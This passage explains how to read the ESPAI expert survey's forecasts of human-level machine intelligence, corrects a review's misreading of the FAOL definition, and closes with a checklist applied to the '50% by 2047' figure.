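Most readers will never see the questionnaire, so errors in summaries are hard to spot. For both HLMI and FAOL, the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. But Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, say that FAOL requires "economic deployment" as well as capability. The error is easy to believe because such a requirement would explain why FAOL's date is so much later than HLMI's. Charts can mislead too. The narrow band around ESPAI's published curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how closely experts agree. A band containing 95% of their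 individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

The checklist below takes ESPAI's "50% chance of HLMI by 2047" as its example.

| Question to ask | Answer for this figure |
|---|---|
| What had to happen? | Machines become able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them |
| Does the figure depend on a condition? | Yes, that science continues without major disruption |
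| What did respondents see as they answered? | Blanks beside three dates or three probabilities |
| Did another format give a different answer? | Yes, 2040 from people who wrote in years and 2057 from people who wrote in probabilities |
| How could people say "never"? | Only by typing it, and the analysts entered it as 100 million years |
| How did the analysts combine the answers? | They fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers and took the mean probability for each year |
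| How much did people disagree? | Among those who wrote in years, the middle 70% put an even chance 7 to 50 years away |
| When did people answer? | October 2023, before three years of rapid progress in AI |
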